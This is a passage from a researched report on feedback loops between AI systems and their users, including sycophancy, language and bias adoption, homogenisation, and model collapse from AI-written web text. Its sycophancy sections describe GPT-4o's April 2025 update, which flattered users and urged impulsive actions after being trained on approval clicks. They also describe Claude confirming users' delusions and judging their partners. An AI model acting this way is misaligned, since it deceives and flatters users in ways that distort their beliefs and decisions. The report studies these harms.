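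This loop runs through institutions. Facebook's ranking changed which posts did well, organisations changed what they published in response, and their posts and the resulting comments became material for later rankings. The evidence that organisations responded this way is suggestive but thin. It consists largely of what parties and publishers told Facebook, and there is no comparison group, so Polish politics might have become more negative anyway. The ranking relied on predictions of how people would react, so the new posts and comments could feed back into the system, but no public study isolates their effect on later versions.

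The episode also limits what the 2020 experiments can show. Parties had already had more than two years to adapt, so users whom the researchers moved to a chronological feed still saw posts that parties had written for the algorithm. Facebook made a partial correction in 2020, about two years after the change, by weakening part of the formula for civic and health posts, according to the Journal.

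### How approval can reward sycophancy

A social media feed mostly chooses among posts that already exist, while a chatbot writes a new reply to each message. Li and colleagues suggest that this could tighten the feedback loop, especially if the chatbot also remembers earlier conversations. They present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has compared the size of the effects.

In preference training, a slight bias toward flattery in people's ratings can make a model flatter users much more often. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its drafts, and the scoring system rates those drafts slightly higher than equally good drafts without flattery. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of eight equally good drafts, the winner will be flattering whenever at least one of the eight is, which happens 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, of the time. Real drafts differ in many other ways, which weakens the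 effect, but it can still be large.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how such a bias can get past a developer's checks. The update combined a new reward for thumbs-up clicks with changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

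The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its community forum). After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

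The episode is direct evidence that people's reactions feed back into an AI system. It is weaker evidence that the clicks caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company also did not publish any measurement of whether people who used the model that week changed their beliefs or behaviour.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". They say "potential" because a transcript usually can't show what the person values or did next.

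To protect privacy, language models did the reading. One model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms doubtful or delusional beliefs, or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
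| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, while moderate ones are several times more common. Even at the severe rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

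In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told users they were right that intelligence agencies were stalking them, or that they were prophets. In cases of value judgement distortion, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said who was in the wrong. In cases of action distortion, it often wrote complete scripts for messages to romantic partners, which users appeared to send unchanged. Users generally asked for these responses, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and rarely pushed back.

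Conversations with potential for reality distortion tended to escalate. A user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user then built a more elaborate claim on it. This feedback loop can occur within a single conversation, without any retraining of the model.

The researchers found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then returned to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't necessarily go back and tell the chatbot. However, all the rates depend on a model's ratings. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but on a four-level scale a moderate case could still be rated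 severe.

### Why flagged conversations got more approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause of the increase is unknown. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, around when the increase began, but the rise continued gradually over several months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up more of the rated sample. In that case, the trend would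 reflect a change in who gives feedback and why, rather than a change in individual users.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, but it stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users usually click thumbs-up before they feel any regret, and someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to regret it. A developer who trained a model on such clicks could therefore reward it for distorting users' beliefs, judgements or actions.

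To test part of this link, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. They then scored the answers with a model that Anthropic had trained to rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers, although users themselves seem to favour such answers.

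That result is evidence against a strong amplifying loop through this particular scoring model, but it doesn't rule one out for a developer that relies more heavily on user clicks. Even without such a loop, training that neither rewards nor penalizes a harmful habit won't remove it. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined over successive generations of its models.

### Experiments with chatbot users

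Transcripts can't establish that a chatbot changed anyone, because a person who seeks confirmation may have held the belief already. Many tests of sycophancy don't show this either. They check, for example, whether a model abandons a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?" *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such tests and found none that measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

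In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic answers affect people, using two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

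The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so this is good evidence that sycophancy influences people, at least in the short term. People also rated the sycophantic answers higher, and preference training uses such ratings. The evidence for dependence is weaker because it comes from what people said they would do, rather than from months of observed use.

Longer trials have looked mainly at well-being. Randomised trials from 2025 by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues found no discernible long-term benefit from sustained interaction with AI, though this is not evidence of harm. Luettgau and colleagues found no such benefit even though their participants readily followed the AI's personal advice.

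None of these researchers used participants' ratings to train another model. Their experiments, like the field experiments on feeds, show that the systems influence people, and Cheng and colleagues also show that people approve of the answers that influenced them. The GPT-4o update is the clearest example of people's reactions feeding back into training, but nobody measured how it influenced users.

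## Do people take over the language and judgements of AI systems?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained an algorithm on people's judgements and then showed its answers to new people, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in all. The experiments on feeds and chatbots had instead started with a finished system and measured its effect on users.

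### A slightly biased group trains a very biased algorithm

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. When it judged new sets, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

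A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then alongside the network. In each of the 300 rounds with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time alone, rising to an average of 56.3% alongside the network and 61.4% in the last 50 of those rounds. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its tendency and were not simply copying it.

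The network exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy, with only 63% of the first group's answers correct. When a set of faces does little to predict how a person will label it, a system trained to match the labels does best by guessing the more common label. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct labels with the same 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points.

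The network multiplied the original bias by about five, and its users adopted about two fifths of the network's bias. Together, these effects roughly doubled the original bias, from 3 points to 6. But nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so the experiment did not complete the feedback loop. The original bias was also largest in the first group's early rounds and shrank as they went on, so people working alone might have corrected it.

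### People compared with AI

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then answered "more sad" 55% of the time, about as often as the first group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, did not become significantly more biased.

This could be because people had less bias to pass on than the network, or because participants trusted a machine more. The researchers separated the two explanations by misleading some participants about whether the answers came from people or the network.

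| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Both explanations hold. Labelling other people's answers as an AI's almost tripled how often participants deferred to them. Participants also became more biased after seeing the network's answers than after seeing people's, whichever label the answers carried.

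An AI system can also teach people to judge better. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After practice with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the answer by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points in its direction, and by more in a follow-up with longer exposure. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong. If people don't notice what they have learned from a biased system, they are unlikely to correct for it.

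The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after seeing some of these pictures, participants looked at six faces, one of them a white man's, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%, while a control group who saw abstract patterns showed no rise. Participants made their second choice straight after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts.

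Evidence from more realistic judgements is mixed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the correlation between human forecasters' errors and those of language models fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release. It should have risen if forecasters were absorbing the models' errors. The high earlier figure suggests that the models had learned people's existing biases from their training data. The fall is harder to interpret, because the mix of forecasting questions may have changed.

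### ChatGPT's favourite words in podcasts

Chatbots overuse certain words, so researchers can look for those words to trace chatbots' influence on people's language outside the laboratory. Unscripted speech is better evidence of this influence than written text, because a chatbot may have produced the text.

In the largest study of this kind, researchers used software to screen out scripted speech, then transcribed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes. To find ChatGPT's favourite words, they had OpenAI's models polish, improve or clarify texts that people had written, mostly before ChatGPT's release, and compared how many texts contained each word before and after the revision. "Delve" stood out, as the odds that a scientific abstract contained it rose about 380-fold when GPT-3.5 revised the abstracts.

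Words also come into fashion without AI, so the researchers had to estimate how each word's use would have changed without ChatGPT. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path over the six years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They left out words that ChatGPT strongly favoured or avoided, as well as close synonyms, which the favoured word might partly replace. The change in the mix's use after ChatGPT's release served as the estimate.

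"Delve", "showcase", "boast", "intricacies" and "meticulous" all suddenly became more common after the release. The rise was earliest and strongest in podcasts about science and technology. The researchers found no such rise when they reran the analysis with a false release date, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

The same team tested the mechanism in an experiment with 496 people. A chatbot described pictures to them, always using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Participants then spent three minutes on puzzles before describing new pictures aloud. The chatbot's choice of a word raised participants' use of it by 36 percentage points, and only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other. So a chatbot may influence each listener's vocabulary no more than a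 person would, but it can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

The podcast data cannot show where a speaker picked up a word. A host might have got "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with its help, or from a guest who used it. ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the comparison words, which would distort the estimates. Podcast hosts and their guests are also not a random sample of English speakers.

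In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker version of the same pattern in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Of the 20 AI-associated words they could test, 14 became more common after 2022 and 6 became less common. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. The synonyms of these words showed no overall trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

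The pattern extends beyond English, at least in writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news text from 2020–2021 with text from 2023–2024. AI-associated words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15%, while matched words fell by 4.5%. Some of the increase could come from journalists publishing a chatbot's sentences, so this is weaker evidence than the podcasts of how people themselves use language.

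### Why "delve" declined

The rise of "delve" did not last. In the larger podcast study, its use dropped sharply after newspapers and social media began discussing it as a sign of AI writing, and settled below its level before ChatGPT. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) finds a similar reversal in academic writing, where "delve" rose in 2024 and declined in 2025, though "underscore" kept rising.

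People may have started avoiding "delve" for fear of sounding like a chatbot, or the chatbots may have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, favours the second explanation because only some AI-associated words became less common. Tests in the podcast study also support it. The model's preference for "delve" weakened with each generation, and GPT-5 used the word less than the human authors whose abstracts it revised.

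In speech, the decline of "delve" was probably partly due to people avoiding the word. If they had merely stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have gradually returned to the old level and stayed there. However, people who copy a model that avoids the word would also use it less, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Both involve negative feedback, since the word's popularity led to a response that reduced its use.

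This feedback works only on features that people recognise. The CHI papers also came to use denser wording and a wider vocabulary, and these changes had not reversed by 2026. Counting only "delve" would therefore make AI's influence appear to be fading.

So far the changes affect only a small part of the vocabulary of science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines 14,484 common English words in scientific papers and finds that 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. The words that declined include short, plain ones such as "good" and "happen".

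### When an edit changes the argument

A writer who accepts a chatbot's edits may also end up with a different argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a language model. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among those without access. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as those without access were with theirs.

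The researchers randomly assigned who had access to the model, but not how heavily people used it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, in which case the neutrality came partly from them and not only from the model.

A second test avoids this problem because people and models revised the same drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and gave the drafts and comments to three language models. The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models did this even when the researchers asked them only to correct grammar.

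The measure behind this result converts each essay into a list of numbers, which are affected by changes in tone as well as meaning. Individual edits are easier to interpret. One student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion.

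Such changes can affect people who never asked for AI help. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, where detection software classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Compared with human reviews of the same papers, the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. Researchers who want their papers accepted have a reason to adapt to those criteria, whether or not they use AI themselves. However, the comparison depends on the detector and on another language model that sorted the reviewers' comments into categories.

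### Better stories that are more alike

The spread of a chatbot's favourite words does not by itself show homogenisation, a loss of variety across people's language, ideas or decisions. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that researchers would also have to show that people are using the alternatives less. In the larger podcast study, words that ChatGPT avoids did not decline.

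*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness (how suitable and publishable they were), without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone, and the least creative writers gained the most.

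The stories in both AI groups were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this by representing each story's content as numbers and comparing them with the average for the other stories in its group. The extra similarity equalled about a tenth of the range among stories by people working alone. An idea can be new to each writer and still make the collection less varied, because the same model offers similar ideas to everyone. Each writer does better by accepting the help, so nobody has a personal reason to protect the collection's variety.

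The effect of AI on the variety of people's writing depends on the kind of help they take. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. When an AI system suggested metaphors, the average similarity score rose from 0.42 to 0.46 among native English speakers and from 0.40 to 0.45 among non-native speakers. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI only suggested how to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, but the explanations became more alike.

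Suggested metaphors also raised the ratings of weak work more than those of the best work. Dong and Yakura then tried to reproduce the human variety by giving language models each participant's background. Each simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had used AI suggestions.

Incentives can restore some of the lost variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes two randomised trials, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use a chatbot as they liked. Most of that half asked it for a complete draft, and the drafts were very similar, with many stories opening "I woke up". The participants' edits recovered much of the lost variety.

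Some participants earned a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with AI, the originality bonus led to clearly more varied pitches. The smaller story trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. People who wrote without AI still produced the most varied work. Experienced AI users relied more on the AI's suggestions and wrote more similar texts. The results suggest that homogenisation will be weaker where people gain by standing out, as in a competition, than in routine work.

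All these experiments lasted minutes. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that variety keeps falling as more people use the same AI agent. Giving people different agents and more detailed control over the work preserves some of that variety. The paper also cites a study in which people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to AI.

### Human data that AI has already influenced

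Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that filtering AI text out of training data cannot restore behaviour uninfluenced by AI. If a podcast host says "boast" because of ChatGPT, even a perfect filter will keep the transcript, because a person said it. Paying the host to write something new would not help either. An archive from before chatbots avoids the problem but does not cover the years since.

People can take over an AI system's judgements as well as its words. The term "AI delegation" has been used to mean adopting a system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking or thought. Skipping the doctor because of a chatbot's answer about a symptom may be delegation, but just asking what the symptom might mean is not. Once people delegate, records of their choices partly reflect the system's advice, even though a person made every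 choice.

No one knows how often this happens. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure people's intentions or reported use of AI, and few observe whether people act on its advice. They expect decisions to become most alike where a few similar models advise people who have little access to other expertise. Varied models, personalised answers and distrust of algorithms could weaken the effect. AI might even make decisions more varied by showing people options they would not have considered.

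They also acknowledge that nobody has studied the closed loop. To study it for language and advice, researchers would have to follow people and successive models over a long period and find a comparison group that AI had not already influenced.

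## What happens when AI-written text fills the sources AI learns from?

AI-written text on the web can also reach later models directly, through their pretraining data. The effect depends on how much of the web is AI-written and how much new human writing is added alongside it.

### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages dating back to 2019 from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for pretraining. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

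AI detectors flag some human text by mistake and miss some AI text, so the researchers corrected for both errors. They measured false alarms by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. They measured misses using collections of texts whose origin was known. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and caught about 72% of AI-generated English text. With those error rates, if the detector flags 20% of pages, the true share of AI-generated pages is (20 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or about 23%. The full model uses different error rates for different kinds of page.

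The margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, may understate the uncertainty. The miss rate comes from test collections because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be AI-written. In languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36% of AI text in tests. The researchers ran a second detector on English pages, but they estimated that it barely distinguished AI pages from human ones.

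Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used the same detector, but the Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, used a cut-off that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a stricter standard. Pew also did not correct for AI pages that the detector missed. If the detector missed 28% of them, a correction would raise the 10% only to about 13%, so most of the gap must have other causes. The stricter cut-off may have missed more of the text that was only lightly edited, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages. The true level is uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise.

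Newer pages contain more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although few pages give a publication date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found the same share among websites newly published by mid-2025.

AI text is also most common on the least central sites, meaning those that few important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, but 11.6% in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The share was about 6% on US government and university domains. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text than one who samples pages at random. These figures leave out most social media and any page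 with fewer than about 80 words.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that the AI-written sites in their sample were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites, and that months with more AI text had less variety overall. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy, although three quarters of the US adults they surveyed believed there had been one. The link between AI text and lower variety is a correlation over 33 months, so something else that changed in that period could explain the loss of variety.

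### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. By late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

Suppose a collection has 100 texts about birds, 90 on common species and one on each of ten rare species. A model learns these proportions perfectly and generates 100 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. Each new text has a 1% chance of being about a particular rare species, so the chance that none of the 100 covers it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Three or four of the ten rare species will typically vanish in the first round. They cannot come back, because the next model's training data has no texts about them. On average, fewer than five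 of the ten remain after two rounds and fewer than three after five. If the process continues long enough, a single species will fill the collection.

The models in this example make no errors, so the loss comes entirely from random sampling. Real models also make errors, which can speed up or slow the loss.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on human-written text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Later models got worse at predicting human text. They produced more of the sequences the first model had rated as likely, and some strange text the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

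The proof that collapse is inevitable assumes that each model trains only on a fixed amount of text from the model before it. Developers don't usually throw away all their older data, so the result describes a worst case.

### How human data prevents collapse

In the bird example, an error in the proportions carries over in full to the next round, so the gain is 1 and new random errors keep adding to the old ones. If 10% of each training set is new human writing, only 90% of an error carries over on average, so the gain falls to 0.9 and the random errors stay within limits. Lost species can also return, since ten new human texts have about a 10% chance of covering any given rare species.

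Keeping old data helps too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple linear models can avoid collapse if developers keep the full original dataset. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists theoretical results showing that mixing in human data reduces the problem for several other kinds of model.

Two papers from 2026 prove stronger guarantees for a process more like the real web. Each round adds new human and AI texts to everything collected so far, and the developer cannot tell human from AI text.

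Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that estimates the average and spread of data that follow a bell curve. They prove that any constant share of human data, however small, eventually brings the estimates to the true values. A shrinking share can also be enough. The exact condition is that a sum over all rounds must grow without limit, where each round adds the human share of its new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole collection.

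If every batch is the same size, the newest batch's share of the collection after t rounds is roughly 1/t. The condition is then met if the human share of each batch stays constant, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. It is not met if the human share also shrinks like 1/t, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 2. Even without any new human data, keeping the old data holds the expected squared error of the estimated average to at most twice its value in the first round.

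Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove an upper bound on error that holds for many kinds of model. After t rounds, the error is at most a constant times t⁻ʳ, where r is the smaller of the human share of new data and the rate at which the model learns from purely human data. Suppose the rate for purely human data is 0.5. If 80% of new data is human, r is 0.5, and the bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If only 10% is human, r is 0.1, and the number of rounds must increase 1,024-fold to halve the bound, so a model could avoid collapse and still hardly improve.

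Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model for 50 rounds. When its training data contained no human text, the variety of its output fell almost to nothing. With 10% human text in each round, its output kept most of its variety, and the model continued to get better at predicting human writing.

### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees assume that the human data come from an unchanging and unbiased source. Wang and colleagues prove that if the human data have a lasting bias, the models converge on the biased version. People who have picked up words that a chatbot uses unusually often could supply such biased data.

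Both papers also assume that a model produces outputs in the same proportions as it learned them. In practice, developers often adjust a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer, and this effect builds with every round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) includes temperature in its model of training.

Suppose people choose the rarer of two phrases 10% of the time. A model that has learned this rate will use the phrase only 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.8. Under the equation Marchi and colleagues use, the learned rate settles over repeated rounds of training at about 7% if half of the new data is human, about 1.5% if a tenth is, and zero if none is.

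Marchi and colleagues also show that an earlier guarantee understated how much human data is needed. In their version, the amount rises steeply with the number of outputs a model can produce. Meeting their condition is enough to keep a model stable, but a model might also remain stable with less human data.

The theory does not yet closely match commercial training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly cover cross-entropy, a standard measure of error in training language models. The result also does not account for people selecting and editing AI text before publishing it.

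Results with larger amounts of AI text are mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a training set with as little as 0.1% AI-written data can stop a model from improving as the set grows. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on AI-rephrased text, mixed with natural text, did not necessarily harm a model and could help it, but training on AI-written textbooks produced some of the patterns of model collapse. These experiments covered a single round, so they cannot show what happens over many rounds.

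So far, collapse has not stopped generative models from improving dramatically, as Turgeman and Tirer note. But a developer's newest model can improve for many reasons, so models could still be gradually losing rare knowledge. It is also unclear whether a mixture of different companies' models would degrade in the same way as one model that trains on its own output.

### Retrieval collapse

AI text can affect a chatbot's answers even if the model isn't retrained. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and the pages they find may be AI-written. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how search results change as the number of AI-written pages grows.

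The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each. A small language model, told to write like a specialist in search rankings, then combined material from those pages into 20 new articles per question. The researchers added these articles to the original pages one at a time, until AI had written 67% of the pool. They ranked the pages separately with BM25, a standard keyword formula, and with a language model. Another language model answered the questions from the top ten results.

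| AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten, by keywords | AI share of the top ten, by language model | Correct answers, keyword ranking | Correct answers, language model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Both rankings favoured the AI articles, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before, so a user would have had no reason to complain. The steady accuracy is not surprising, because the articles repeated information from the original pages and were correct more often (67% compared with 52%).

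As AI-written text fills the sources AI learns from, those sources provide less independent evidence. Suppose three pages each have a 20% chance of giving the wrong date for an event. If their writers worked independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of the pages are AI rewrites of the first and keep its date, the chance is 20%. A chatbot that relies on any one page will be right 80% of the time in both cases, so its average accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. But in the second case the pages always agree, so neither the chatbot nor its user can detect a wrong date by comparing them.

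Accuracy on old questions can also stay high after people stop writing new pages. Yu and colleagues used questions whose answers already existed and kept all ten original pages in the pool, so their test could not measure how well the system would answer questions about a recent event that only one reporter had covered.

In a second test, the researchers added articles with deliberate factual errors. The language model ranking kept almost all of these out of the top ten. With the keyword ranking, the false articles made up 19% of the top ten by the end, although the share of correct answers fell only from 68% to 66%. So a good ranking system can reject many false articles and still let accurate copies displace the pages they came from.

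The experiment was a simulation, and real search results may contain less AI text. Both rankings judged pages only by their text, whereas a search engine can also consider links, and AI text is most common on sites with few important links. Yu and colleagues also did not feed the chatbot's answers back into the pool, so they showed only one step of the feedback loop.

### If people stop contributing

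The mathematical guarantees depend on a continuing supply of human writing, and AI may reduce that supply. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who finds the answer there may never open the page it came from. A news publisher then loses advertising income or a possible subscriber, and Wikipedia loses a possible editor. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, there is no public reply for other programmers or later models to learn from.

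A fall in traffic or activity since 2022 does not by itself show that AI is responsible. Programmers may post fewer questions because a site already has answers to the common ones, and readers may have moved to video or social media. Suppose a forum with 1,000 new questions a month was losing 5% a year before chatbots arrived. On that trend, it would have about 815 a month four years later. If it has 400, the earlier decline accounts for about 185 of the 600 lost questions, leaving about 415 for chatbots and any other new causes. Comparing topics that chatbots handle well with topics they handle badly would be a better test, because a general loss of interest should affect both.

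If chatbots do draw people away from public forums, the chatbots could eventually run short of new answers to learn from. A chatbot trained on years of public answers would still do well on familiar problems, but it would start to fail on software released after people stopped posting answers. Its users might then return to the forum. This would be negative feedback, but it would work only if enough experts were still there to reply, and experts who have left may not come back when the questions do.

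Developers have partial substitutes for people's contributions. They can train on users' chats, and Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI to become more valuable. A chat may show what someone wanted and whether the chatbot's code worked, but it usually lacks an independent expert's answer. Models can also learn from software manuals and by running code. Substitutes are harder to find for local news, where someone has to attend the meeting or interview the witness. To show that this feedback loop exists, researchers would have to show both that AI reduced contributions and that the shortage made a later model worse.

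### What curation and licensing change

Curation means choosing which texts go into a training set. According to Turgeman and Tirer's theory, removing AI text makes the most difference when such text is more than half of each new batch, because learning slows down then. But a developer who relies on detectors to find AI text will keep some of it and discard some human writing.

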